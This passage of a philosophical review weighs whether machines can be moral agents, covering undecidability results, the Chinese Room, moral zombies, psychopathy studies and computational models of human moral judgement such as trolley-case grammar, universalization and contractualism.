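Language models have changed the problem a good deal. Dennett's robots stored facts as separate sentences and had to search them for the ones that mattered. A language model's architecture instead lets every word in a passage affect how the model processes later ones, and training adjusts how strong each effect is. If a user mentions that the woman has her brother's insulin in her bag, a current model will usually bring it up in its answer, although nobody wrote a rule about insulin. LIDA's designers needed attention codelets to do this and did not know how to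 write them. It is now hard to maintain that no mechanism could find what is relevant in a description.

But whoever wrote the description had already done much of the selecting. On the pavement, the woman could see forty shop signs, a parked van, the station clock and the man's hand pressed to his chest. A user who types out her dilemma mentions the hand but not the shop signs. Mentioning the insulin is itself a hint that it matters. A delivery robot has to select the relevant facts from everything its cameras record, and a good answer to a typed dilemma is only weak evidence that it could do this. Language models also overlook relevant facts in written cases, at measurable rates.

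### What the mathematics rules out

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, proved that no computer can always find the right option in a variant of the trolley problem they devised. This holds even though the variant has one clearly right option, complete information and no element of chance.

In their story, an engineer with a villainous past delivers the software that will control a railway switch. A robot guard ought to keep her in custody if any input would make the software send a train onto a track where men are working, and to release her otherwise. The robot has the complete source code and unlimited time.

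The proof starts from the *halting problem*, which is to work out whether a given program will ever stop when run on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve it in every case. If a checker always gave the right answer, a programmer could use it to write a contrary program. This program would take the text of any program and run the checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text. If the answer was yes, the contrary program would run for ever, and if the answer was no, it would stop. When given its own text, the contrary program would therefore do the opposite of what the checker predicted, so a checker that is always right cannot exist.

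Englert and colleagues then turn any halting question into a question about the engineer. Take a program *B* and an input *y*. The switch software receives an input of length *n* and runs *B* on *y* for *n* steps. If *B* stops within that time, the software sends the train towards the workers. Otherwise it leaves the switch in the safe position. Some input will therefore cause a crash if and only if *B* eventually stops on *y*. A robot that always judged the engineer correctly could be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Requiring fast software doesn't help, because this software always finishes quickly.

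The proof is sound, but the robot fails because it lacks a fact about a computer program, and it may still know that it should protect the workers and free the innocent. The proof also shows only that any robot will fail on some possible software, and Englert and colleagues allow that such cases might be rare and artificial. As a practical solution, they recommend making producers supply a computer-checkable proof that their software meets its specification. A robot that refused all software without such a proof would reject some harmless programs, but it would not have to solve the halting problem.

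*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) uses the halting problem to argue against machines that learn their ethics from the bottom up. It requires a moral agent to reach new decisions in time in all circumstances, and argues that nobody can be certain a machine always will. An engineer could add a timer that makes the machine act on a prepared default, but the paper does not count falling back on earlier decisions as acting morally. This standard seems too strict, because a paramedic who follows her training when she has no time to think is not failing as a moral agent. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) gives a good reason for the timer, since a machine that deliberated so long that it almost always did nothing would not deserve to be called moral.

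Stenseke's survey concerns problems that a computer can solve in principle but perhaps not in any reasonable time. Suppose the woman can stay with the man, call an ambulance, ring her brother or stop a passer-by. She can combine these four actions in 15 ways, or 64 if the order matters. With thirty possible actions, there are more than a billion combinations even if the order doesn't matter. If the value of a combination can't be worked out from its parts, the only sure way to find the best one is to check them all.

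Predicting consequences is also hard. Computer scientists usually call a problem *tractable* if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. Exact inference in networks of probable causes is *NP-hard*, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a tractable method. Even approximate inference is NP-hard in general. Planning under partial information with no end date is undecidable, like the halting problem. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible and that developers should aim for the best machines they can build with limited resources.

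Many other hardness results depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the hypothesis with a computer-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, so those results lost that support. None of the results above relies on the hypothesis. Englert and colleagues need no assumption about speed, and the count of combinations is simple arithmetic. Stenseke gets from "NP-hard" to "intractable" by assuming that P ≠ NP, which is still an open question and means roughly that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly.

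Stenseke's claim that the running time of intractable problems grows exponentially or faster is too strong. Some methods are slower than tractable ones but faster than exponential ones, such as a method that takes 2^√*n* steps. For a problem of size 30, it needs about 45 steps, while an exponential method that takes 2^*n* steps needs about a billion. At size 10,000 it needs about 10^30 steps, which is still too many to be practical. An NP-hard moral problem may therefore be easier than his description suggests, though still hard.

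### The same limits on people

A person on the pavement doesn't search a billion plans either. If people judge well without finding the best combination of actions, then good judgement doesn't require finding it, and a machine may take shortcuts too. Stenseke proposes what he calls the Moral Tractability Thesis, that limits on computation also constrain human moral thinking. If so, a theory in which people solve intractable problems is probably wrong about human psychology. He admits that the thesis rests on speculative assumptions about the mind.

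*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) extends the idea to any finite agent. It distinguishes moral breadth, which is how many beings the agent considers, from moral depth, which is how much it reasons about the way those beings affect one another. An agent with limited resources has to trade one for the other. The woman can think carefully about the stranger and her brother, or briefly about everyone who might be waiting for the ambulance she calls. Kanwal and colleagues regard the familiar ethical theories as efficient strategies for situations that demand different amounts of breadth and depth.

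Davenport holds that human thinking is itself computational, in which case other materials could support the same moral abilities. A critic could instead hold that human judgement goes beyond anything a computer can do. The formal results can't settle this disagreement, because they are about computers, and Englert and colleagues explicitly make no claim about a human guard in the robot's place. To use their theorem to distinguish people from machines, the critic would have to show that a person could read any switch program and always tell whether it was safe, which programmers regularly fail to do with software they wrote themselves.

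## Whether correct verdicts without understanding or feeling count

Suppose someone does find a program of manageable size that gives the right verdict in every case. The delivery robot that runs it stops for the injured man, rolls past the sunbather and takes proper account of the insulin. Descartes could no longer point to any failures, but several philosophers would still deny that the robot makes moral judgements. They think moral judgement requires more than correct verdicts, but they disagree about whether the robot is missing understanding, feeling, the right reasons, a life of its own, or the ability to answer for what it does.

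### The Chinese Room

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), the philosopher John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in notes in Chinese, and he follows the rules to choose which characters to pass back, identifying them only by their shapes. His replies are so good that the people outside think he is a native speaker, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running those rules as a program does nothing more than he does, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

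Suppose a note describes the woman, her promise and the man on the pavement. Searle follows the rules and passes back the characters for "she should stay and help him". The answer is right, but he doesn't know that anyone is hurt, or even that the note is about people. If the robot is in his position, it processes the words "harm" and "promise" without knowing what they mean.

The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the man, the rulebook and the notes together understand Chinese. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's head understands Chinese either. Searle answered that if he memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and would still understand no Chinese. His critics say that his head would then contain two systems, and that the English-speaking one need not know what the other knows. Both sides are now relying on intuitions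 about a man who has memorised an impossibly long book, and it is hard to see why anyone should trust those intuitions. Like the visitor to Leibniz's mill, Searle may have missed the understanding because he looked for it in one part of the system.

Another reply puts the room inside a robot with cameras and wheels. Searle said that the pictures would reach him as more symbols. But the symbol for "injured" would now appear when somebody was injured and would make the robot go for help, which connects the word to the world in a way that passing notes does not. Philosophers still disagree about whether this kind of connection is enough for meaning.

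Searle thought that the brain was a machine and that its biology produced understanding, so his argument counts against computational models of moral judgement but not against the idea that some physical mechanism produces such judgement. It is less clear whether the argument counts against moral competence, because the room's answer depends on the morally relevant fact. If the note had described a sunbather, the room would have given a different answer. Anyone who uses the room against the competence claim has to say that acting "on the basis of" a fact requires more than this dependence.

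Language models now produce the kind of fluent replies that Searle had to imagine. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a mind behind fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds. Users did this even with ELIZA, an early chatbot with very shallow replies. Freire and colleagues add that some of these perceptions may be correct. We would expect fluent moral answers both from a system that understood and from Searle's room, so fluency does little to distinguish them.

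### Moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that moral agency requires feeling. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that matches a human being molecule for molecule and behaves the same way but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and apologise for its mistakes without feeling sympathy or remorse. Véliz regards algorithms as partial zombies because they already make decisions that people used to make, such as whom to hire, but, she argues, feel nothing.

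Véliz argues that a moral agent must respond to moral reasons, and that nobody can respond to a reason without understanding it. She thinks that understanding why it matters that something hurts requires knowing what hurting is like. She doesn't require experience of every kind of pain, since people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. But a being that has never felt anything has no experience to draw on. If a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps off, Véliz doubts that it has responded to her reason. Similarly, when a robot offers to carry somebody's heavy shopping, she thinks the person's tired arms are part of the robot's instructions rather than its reason for helping.

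The claim that moral agents need feelings can mean two things. One is that nothing else could guide moral behaviour as well as feeling does. People imagine what an act would do to someone, flinch, and hold back. On this view, a machine without feelings must use proxies and will therefore make errors. For example, a robot ordered never to make anyone cry would refuse to vaccinate children. The other is that even a perfect zombie, which behaves exactly like a person but feels nothing, would not be a moral agent, although it would make no errors that a person wouldn't make.

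Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies mainly to the second claim. Semler distinguishes *phenomenal* consciousness (what an experience feels like) from *access* consciousness (having information available for reasoning, memory and action). A zombie has only access consciousness. Semler agrees that moral agents need access consciousness, but argues that they can act, have moral concepts, and understand and respond to moral reasons without phenomenal consciousness.

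Acting for moral reasons may not require feeling. A teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without any feeling of wanting, and can believe that Switzerland is a country without any feeling of believing it. If beliefs and desires need not involve feeling, a machine might believe that helping a stranger is right, want to do what is right, and help for that reason.

Concepts such as pain are harder, but a being that had never felt pain could still know that causing it is bad, that those who feel it want it to stop, and how it changes their behaviour. People rely on such knowledge when they conclude that it is wrong to hurt an octopus, although nobody knows what suffering is like for an octopus. Semler borrows the philosopher Alison Hills's list of the abilities involved in understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in her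 own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar but not identical case. Feeling is not on the list, and an examiner could test each ability.

Véliz can answer that everyone who worries about octopuses has felt pain of some kind. Semler concedes that no known being understands morality without any consciousness, so the claim is partly speculative. But Semler also asks how having felt a little pain could let a person understand, say, a refugee's situation. The challenge is fair for most of morality, but less so for pain itself. A woman blind from birth can have the concept of red and use it well, but there is something about red she doesn't know. The dispute is over whether a similar gap in knowledge of pain matters morally, and Semler has shown only that nobody has yet explained why it should.

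### Acting for the right reasons

Semler argues that to respond to moral reasons, an agent has to notice the morally relevant features of a situation, treat them as counting for or against an action, and be ready to act differently if they change. If a man choosing between two ways home notices that taking the shorter one would injure a bystander but gives that fact no weight, he has done only the first of these.

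In their second argument against autonomous weapons, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser require more than correct actions. They imagine a sociopathic soldier who takes no pleasure in killing but never counts the fact that an act will hurt someone as a reason against it. He fights in a just war and kills only legitimate targets. They also imagine a racist soldier who enlists because he hates the enemy's ethnic group but keeps to the rules of war. They think it would be wrong to some degree to send either man to fight, even if he did exactly what a good soldier would do. They believe an artificial system cannot take anything as a reason, so an autonomous weapon would resemble the sociopath.

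One might respond that the racist has a bad motive whereas a machine has none, which makes it more like a landmine. Purves and colleagues answer that a landmine does not choose whom to kill. They accept the odd consequence that their objection to autonomous weapons would apply to a clever landmine that spared civilians but not to an ordinary one. They also allow that other considerations could outweigh the objection, for example if autonomous weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

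Their argument therefore concerns the moral worth of an act, not its rightness. The man on the pavement gets help whether or not the robot's stopping has moral worth. For the competence claim, much depends on their premise that a machine can't have the belief-like attitudes needed to take something as a reason. Semler points out that the most popular theories define belief by internal representations, patterns of behaviour, or causes and effects. None of these definitions includes experience, so the premise needs a defence beyond the example of the two soldiers.

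In discussing the sociopathic soldier, Purves and colleagues assume that psychopaths cannot appreciate moral reasons, but they acknowledge that the data also fit the view that psychopaths recognise moral facts and are not moved by them.

### The evidence from psychopathy

Psychopaths can help test whether moral judgement depends on feeling, because they have reduced empathy and guilt but often normal intelligence. If it does, their moral judgement should be impaired.

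*Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2013) describes a task, first designed for children, that psychologists have used to test this. Children as young as three agree that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but say that hitting is wrong even with the teacher's permission. Talking in class is a *conventional* wrong, and hitting is a *moral* one. In 1995, the psychologist James Blair reported that a small group of imprisoned psychopaths did not reliably draw this distinction, and attributed the failure to their lack of empathy.

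Surprisingly, the psychopaths tended to err by saying that every transgression was wrong even with permission. If they had thought that all rules were mere conventions, they should have said that even hitting was fine with permission. Blair suggested that they wanted to seem reformed in the hope of early release.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl removed that incentive in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012). They asked 109 imprisoned offenders to sort a list of transgressions and told them that exactly half would be wrong even without a rule against them, so the offenders could not call everything seriously wrong. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but intelligence did, explaining 54% of the variation according to Levy. However, offenders with higher scores on the emotional component of psychopathy did somewhat worse.

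Levy thinks the new design changed the question. Blair had asked offenders what they themselves thought was wrong, whereas Aharoni and colleagues asked what normal people would think. An anthropologist can answer the second question about a culture whose morality she rejects. Telling the offenders that half the items were moral also gave them help they wouldn't have in everyday life. On his reading, intelligent psychopaths have learned how other people use moral words, and their emotional deficit shows when that knowledge isn't enough. His explanation fits both findings, but the study did not test it directly.

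Other results are mixed. Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011), in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, found that among 222 male offenders, those with higher psychopathy scores gave less support to preventing harm and to fairness, but no less to authority, loyalty or purity. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students said whether the act in each dilemma was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with stronger psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would harm one person for a greater benefit, but no more likely to call it acceptable. *Anticipation of guilt for everyday moral transgressions* likewise reports no link between such traits and judgements of wrongness, though its sample of 32 people was too small to rule out a modest effect.

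By contrast, *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports that psychopathy does affect judgements about causing distress. It argues that the standard dilemmas miss this effect because they test abstract principles, which people can apply without feeling anything. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes an online experiment that applied Levy's distinction by asking some participants what they personally found acceptable and others what society would. Psychopathy seemed to involve differences both in people's own standards and in their grasp of society's.

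So people with blunted moral feelings can learn much of what others count as wrong, which is evidence that some people can sort right from wrong without normal feelings. But psychopaths do feel pain and pleasure, which may have helped them learn, so this isn't evidence that a being with no feelings at all could do the same. It also doesn't settle whether psychopaths believe the verdicts they give. Levy's objection applies more strongly to language models, which have learned from what people write. When a model calls an act wrong, it may be doing what the intelligent offenders did, even if it is asked for its own opinion.

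### What consciousness might do in a decision

If consciousness helps people to decide well, a machine without it might decide badly. Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), in *Consciousness and Ethics*, examined this possibility using LIDA. In the theory of mind behind LIDA, many unconscious processes compete for attention, and the mind broadcasts the winning process's information to all the others. That information is conscious in a functional sense, much like Semler's access consciousness.

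Wallach and colleagues suggest that this kind of attention evolved partly for unclear situations. For example, the sight of a distant predator may not trigger flight, but the animal can't safely ignore it. If the animal keeps watching, it may notice that the predator has just eaten, and can go back to feeding its young while checking now and then. Moral dilemmas also lack a ready-made response, so the agent has to keep the situation in mind while considerations for and against an action come up in turn. They conclude that consciousness in this functional sense serves most if not all moral decisions. An engineer could in principle build this kind of consciousness, so its usefulness is a reason to build it rather than an objection to moral machines.

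Wallach and colleagues admit that their model may not capture felt experience. They suggest that if feeling is the foundation of empathy, evidence that an agent is sensitive to what others feel might count as evidence that it has feelings itself. But such sensitivity may show only *cognitive* empathy, which is working out what someone feels, and not *affective* empathy, which is feeling it too. Semler describes psychopaths as high in the first and low in the second. A confidence trickster may be very sensitive to his victim's loneliness without sharing it, and the same might be true of a machine.

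### A life at stake

*Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021) develops Raimond Gaita's argument that moral problems belong to particular people. In the main example, Adam must decide whether to continue treatment for his father, who is in a coma. With treatment, his father will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Without it, he will die and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, follows its recommendation and sleeps soundly. Sparrow finds this shallow. Nobody would call a man shallow for using an app to calculate his mortgage payments, because anyone could do that sum for him. The decision about his father remains Adam's own, and he is the one who will feel remorse if it turns out badly.

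Sparrow also thinks that the weight of moral advice depends on who gives it. The same sentence can be profound from someone who has lived through a similar loss and banal on a tea towel. In his view, a machine has no life that could give its words this authority. It also cannot face a moral decision of its own, because nobody can make sense of the idea that guilt has ruined its life.

In *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, Gogoshin (2023) changes Sparrow's example so that Adam consults Hal, an AI that has observed him for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam is desperate and short of time, and nobody alive knows him better than Hal does. He also knows that the responsibility will still be his. Adam seems far less shallow here than in Sparrow's story, which suggests that the fault there was his thoughtlessness. He would have been just as shallow if he had phoned the ethicists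 and obeyed them. Gogoshin adds that a message on a tea towel may deserve serious thought, whoever wrote it.

But Hal only helps Adam act on Adam's values, and Gogoshin grants that Hal may have none of its own. The new story defends machines more as advisers than as agents. In support of machine agency, Gogoshin points out that people usually do wrong through weakness, selfishness or inattention rather than ignorance, and that a machine might follow its own advice more reliably than people follow theirs. Remorse reforms people after they have done wrong, and the prospect of guilt restrains them beforehand, but something else might do both in a machine.

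Sparrow could accept that and still say that a machine without remorse has not grasped what it did. He holds that no amount of output could show that a machine felt remorse. With other people, we see sorrow in their faces and normally have no reason to doubt it. For us to see remorse in a machine, it would need a similarly expressive body and a place in our daily lives, and he suspects it would then be unclear whether it was still a machine.

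### Blame

The last argument is that a moral agent must be answerable for what it does, and so must be a fit target for blame and punishment. Locking up a robot that values nothing does not punish it, and Véliz calls doing so "mere staging". On this view, such a robot is not a moral agent.

In "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argue that something can be a moral agent without a mind. They define an agent as something that interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can adapt the rules by which it does so. It can be a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm. They call being the source of a good or bad action accountability, and distinguish this from responsibility, which requires the right mental states. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, use similar criteria but add that the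 machine must make ethical judgements and act on them in new situations.

Véliz objects that identifying a moral agent already means identifying someone others can praise or blame. This dispute is partly about what "moral agent" means. Floridi and Sanders's definition includes systems that cause harm without taking it into account, so meeting the definition would not show that a system is morally competent. Véliz's definition ties agency to responsibility, which even a morally competent four-year-old does not fully have. The argument from blame therefore applies to the claim about agency but not the claim about competence.

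Véliz also fears that if people blame machines, the companies that build them will escape blame. This is a good reason to be careful about how people talk about machines, especially in court, but it is not evidence about what a machine can do. Blaming a machine also need not excuse the company that built it, just as parents can be at fault for what a child does even when the child knew better.

### What an observation could answer

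Some of these objections can be tested. If nothing else can do what feeling does, as Véliz's vaccination example suggests, machines without feelings should keep making a recognisable kind of mistake, especially in unfamiliar cases. A machine that rarely made such mistakes would count against her first claim, provided it had no feelings. Observers can also test whether a machine responds to reasons in Semler's sense by changing the reasons and watching what it does.

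Part of the argument from blame is testable too. Blame tells someone that she did wrong and why, demands that she put things right, and is meant to hurt. An observer can check whether a robot that receives a complaint about abandoning a stranger treats the next one differently, including when the next one is a child in a doorway and nobody is watching. She can also check whether the robot distinguishes fair complaints from unfair ones, but not whether a complaint hurts it.

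The remaining objections are Véliz's second claim, Sparrow's demand for real remorse, and Searle's argument, if by understanding he meant something beyond every ability to use words and act on them. No behavioural test could answer these objections. If systems without feelings are as likely to pass a test as systems with them, a pass is no evidence of feeling. Asking a language model about its feelings is little better, because it has learned from many human descriptions of remorse and could produce another whether or not it felt any.

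These views are not unreasonable, but someone who holds one should not cite a chatbot's moral blunders as evidence that it doesn't feel. If a machine's success could not show that it feels, then on the same assumptions its failure could not show that it doesn't. To decide, she would need a theory of which physical systems have experiences, and would have to apply it to how the machine is built. Other people have brains and ancestry like hers, which is a sensible basis for treating them differently from robots but doesn't help her decide whether a robot feels.

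She can also accept a good demonstration that the robot will stop for the injured man because he is injured, and agree that its design explains how, but still hold that nothing in the robot cares about him. She could then rely on the robot and blame only its makers when it failed.

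## Testing a model of human moral judgement against human data

The explanation claim is that the delivery robot's design explains something about people. An observer who trusts the robot may still question this claim, and the evidence for it has to come from people. Psychologists usually ask participants to judge a set of cases, then check how well a model predicts their verdicts.

In the crude model of the woman on her way to the station, she should stay if the harm to the stranger outweighs her brother's loss plus an extra weight for the promise. To test the model, a psychologist could write a hundred versions of the story with different injuries and losses, use people's verdicts on seventy of them to estimate the extra weight, and then predict their verdicts on the other thirty. Holding some cases back matters because a model with enough adjustable numbers can match any seventy verdicts,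 including flukes.

She would also give the same task to a rival model, such as one based on the idea that people think the woman should simply help whoever is nearest. Both models predict that most people will tell her to stay with a badly hurt stranger, so that case can't distinguish them. A better case would give the stranger a grazed knee and have the brother urgently need the insulin in the woman's bag, because the models would then predict different verdicts.

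### A grammar for trolley cases

The legal scholar John Mikhail borrowed his approach from linguistics. Speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks, and Mikhail proposed that people judge actions by similarly unconscious rules. He tested this on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley heads for five people. In the switch case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, someone can stop it only by pushing a man off a bridge into its path.

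Mikhail's model takes a description of the case as input. It puts the events in order and identifies which caused which. It marks a death as a bad effect and the prevention of a death as a good one. It then separates what the agent intends, either as a goal or as a means, from side effects. It next checks for legal categories such as battery (harmful contact without consent) and applies its rules. The most important rule permits some harm as a side effect of a greater good but forbids battery as a means to it. The model outputs "permissible" for the switch case and "forbidden" for the footbridge case.

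In 2007, Marc Hauser, Mikhail and colleagues reported verdicts from several thousand visitors to a website. Of these, 85% said it was permissible to divert the trolley, and 12% said it was permissible to push the man. Many theories can explain that contrast, because pushing is also violent and done at close range. So they added two cases in which the side track loops back towards the five. In one, the body of a heavy man on the loop would slow the trolley, which makes him a means of saving the five. In the other, a heavy object behind him would slow it, which makes his death a side effect. The bystander does the same thing in both cases, but 56% permitted it in the first and 72% in the second.

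A rival model that only counts lives predicts no difference between the loop cases, so the result supports Mikhail's rule. But the gap is 16 points, compared with 73 in the original pair, which suggests the rule explains only part of the original contrast. Other experiments have found that people condemn a harm more when the agent uses bodily force. Shoving a man off the bridge seems worse than dropping him through a trapdoor, although both use him as a means. Mikhail's model also returns only a verdict, so it cannot predict that opinion will split almost evenly on one of the loop cases.

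Mikhail's model leaves out guilt and anything else that might move a person to act on the verdict. It also starts from a description in which somebody has already picked out the relevant facts.

### Learned values for actions and outcomes

The psychologist Fiery Cushman explained the same trolley verdicts in terms of how people learn. He drew on two kinds of learning program from computer science, which neuroscientists had already used to describe learning in the brain.

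A *model-free* learner stores a value for each type of action and adjusts it after each experience. Suppose a child's value for hitting starts at 0, each punishment counts as −10, and the value moves halfway towards the latest result each time. After one punishment the value is −5, and after two it is −7.5. The child doesn't need to know why hitting turned out badly. A *model-based* learner instead predicts what an action would lead to and values that outcome. On Cushman's account, people do both. Flipping a switch has no history of bad results, so the predicted outcome of one death rather than five determines their judgement. Pushing someone has a strongly negative stored value, which conflicts with the prediction and usually outweighs it.

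If this is right, people should dislike performing a typically harmful action even when they know it will do no harm. Cushman and colleagues asked people to carry out pretend attacks, such as shooting someone with a fake gun or hitting a plastic doll against a table. Participants' blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion, and did so more than when they watched someone else do the same thing. If the aversion came from imagining an injury, watching should have upset them just as much.

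Another study asked people how upset they would be to stab a fellow actor with a stage knife, and to see a footballer break his leg. Distress at performing the action strongly predicted who would reject sacrificing one person to save several, even when the tasks were two years apart, but distress at the outcome predicted little.

Cushman drew on many experiments with different methods, so no single score measures how well his account fits. A more specific successor, *A reinforcement-learning meta-control architecture*, models how people learn how much weight to give rules versus costs and benefits. Its predictions held in a large online experiment on moral learning.

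Cushman's account needs another faculty to classify actions. A nurse who slaps a wasp off a patient's arm makes much the same movement as one who slaps the patient, so the stored value for hitting doesn't help until something distinguishes the two. The account also has trouble explaining why people sometimes call new, harmless actions wrong.

### What if everyone felt free to do it?

Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, studied an action that does harm only if many people do it. In their example, John is one of twenty holidaymakers fishing in a lake, and a new hook would let him catch many more fish. If fewer than three people use the hook, nothing bad will happen, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out. John knows that nobody else will use it. The question is whether it is morally acceptable for him to use it.

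Using the hook would harm nobody and break no rule, yet many people object to it. Levine and colleagues propose that these people imagine what would happen if everyone felt free to use it, rather than if everyone actually did. For example, society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but everyone is already free to become one and few people want to.

The model has two inputs. One is *n*, the number of people who would use the hook if they felt free to, and the other is *U*(*n*), how well things would go for the group if *n* people used it. The model compares this with *U*(0), how well things go if nobody does, and returns the probability that a participant will find John's action acceptable:

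*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(*τ*(*U*(0) − *U*(*n*)) + *β*)).

Here *τ* is how strongly the comparison affects the verdict, and *β* is a general leaning towards approval or disapproval. As an invented example, let *U* be 0 if the fish survive and −1 if they die out, and let *τ* be 2 and *β* be −1. The probability is then 73% if few people want the hook and 27% if many do.

In one version of the story, none of the other holidaymakers wanted the hook. In another, all nineteen wanted it but had decided against using it for the sake of the fish. Among 608 participants, 76% of those who read the first version accepted John's action, compared with 44% of those who read the second. A model based on the actual consequences of John's action and a model that checks whether he breaks a rule both predict no difference.

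A model in which people follow their neighbours' norms could still explain the result, since nineteen people holding back suggests a norm against using the hook. So Levine and colleagues told another 250 people that everyone wanted the hook but had a personal commitment to traditional fishing, and varied only whether heavy use would harm the fish. John's action was acceptable to 93% of people when heavy use would not harm the fish and to 51% when it would. The norms were the same in both versions, so the norm-following model predicts no difference.

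These are unusually good tests of a mechanism, but they don't show that most people use it. In a later experiment, 350 people judged John's action at six levels of interest in the hook. 55% always accepted it, 18% always rejected it, and only 27% changed their verdicts, mainly at the point where enough people were interested to endanger the fish. The average verdict therefore mixes three groups and describes most individuals badly. Levine and colleagues had also excluded half of the people they recruited for this experiment because they failed questions about the story.

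They fitted the formula only to the 27%. Replacing their idealised *U* with other participants' estimates of how things would go improved the fit, lowering the Akaike information criterion, a score that penalises extra adjustable numbers, from 621 to 609. Both scores are for versions of the universalisation model, so the improvement doesn't show whether the model fits better than its rivals. More impressively, the same *τ* and *β* worked whether the fish died out at seven users or at thirteen.

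The model leaves out how people choose the principle to universalise. Levine and colleagues point out that John's action fits both "everybody may use the hook" and "everybody named John may use the hook". Before universalising, a person must also work out who wants the hook and what would happen to the fish. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) suggests that universalising is probably slow and deliberate because it takes so much information. If so, people in a hurry should do it less, and checking this would test the model's steps as well as its verdicts.

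### Imagined bargains

In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues make universalisation part of a larger theory. Ideally, people whose interests conflict would negotiate, but they don't have time to do this for every small matter, such as sharing a taxi. Levine and colleagues suggest that people instead use shortcuts that lead to roughly the agreement they would have reached. One shortcut is to imagine the negotiation, and another, which takes less effort, is to follow a rule that usually suits everybody.

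The theory differs from the view that people try to maximise total benefit. Suppose two people are dividing ten tokens, each worth $1 to Ann and $2 to Bob. Giving Bob all ten produces the largest total, $20, but Ann would not agree to it. A standard theory of bargaining predicts that they will maximise the product of their gains, which means splitting the tokens equally. Five tokens each gives 5 × 10 = 50, whereas six for Ann and four for Bob, for example, gives 6 × 8 = 48.

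Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *When rules are over-ruled*, tested imagined negotiation with a story in which a rich stranger offers to pay Hank to damage his neighbour's property, for example by painting the mailbox blue or demolishing the house. Each of 360 participants judged ten kinds of damage. Depending on the participant's group, Hank stood either to gain between $100 and $1 million or to save his son from being killed. Another 100 people said how much compensation an owner would want for each kind of damage.

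More people accepted the damage when the offer was larger and when the neighbour would want less compensation, as we would expect if they were asking whether the neighbour would agree. A strict rule against touching other people's property predicts neither effect. Maximising total benefit predicts both, so these results can't distinguish it from bargaining. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025) describes further results that help distinguish the two. Participants were more willing to let Hank accept if the neighbour was a reasonable person who would probably have agreed. They also thought it better for Hank to compensate the neighbour than to give the money to charity, which is hard to explain if only the total benefit matters.

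Once again, many participants did something simpler. About 60% judged every case they saw unacceptable. Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Resource‐Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, therefore built a model in which people bargain in their heads when the stakes are high and follow the rule when they are low. According to Le Pargneux, about a third of participants switched in this way, a third always bargained and a third always followed the rule. This picture is more realistic, but a theory that allows for all three groups can fit many patterns of verdicts. It would be more convincing if it could predict beforehand which group a person belonged to.

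People think animals and future generations can be wronged, even though neither can negotiate. Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that Levine and colleagues understate how many such judgements are difficult for their theory and overstate the difficulties of rival theories. Levine and colleagues reply in *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, where they welcome the commentaries for clarifying the theory's limits and revise some of their ideas.

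Other theories can also explain behaviour by shortcuts. If people aim at the greatest total benefit, they might still follow rules because working out the total takes too long. So evidence that people save effort does not favour bargaining in particular. Cases like Ann and Bob's are more useful, because bargaining and maximising total benefit lead to different divisions.

### Judging what someone wanted from how they moved

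The models described so far start from written stories that state the important facts. *Moral dynamics* (Sosa, Ullman and colleagues, 2021) starts from short animations, which are closer to what the woman sees on the pavement. Participants watched, for example, a blue figure push a green figure into a fireball that burns only the green one.

In an early draft, Sosa and colleagues describe the reasoning they attribute to viewers. People act when the reward is worth the effort, so someone who goes to a lot of trouble to cause harm must want it badly. The model uses a physics simulation to estimate the blue figure's force from the figures' movements, and treats that force as a measure of effort. From the effort, it infers how much the figure wanted the harm, then rates how bad its behaviour was. A figure that uses 8 units of effort to push somebody into the fire gets a worse rating than one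 that uses 2. The published version also accounts for how far the figure caused the harm.

The rival theory is that people judge directly from visual features, such as how far the figure travels or whether it touches the other one. In the first experiment, 46 people saw pairs of clips and judged the one with more effort to be worse 79% of the time. In the second, 41 people rated 17 clips. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.91 with ratings predicted from effort and causation, and 0.97 with ratings predicted from visual features, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

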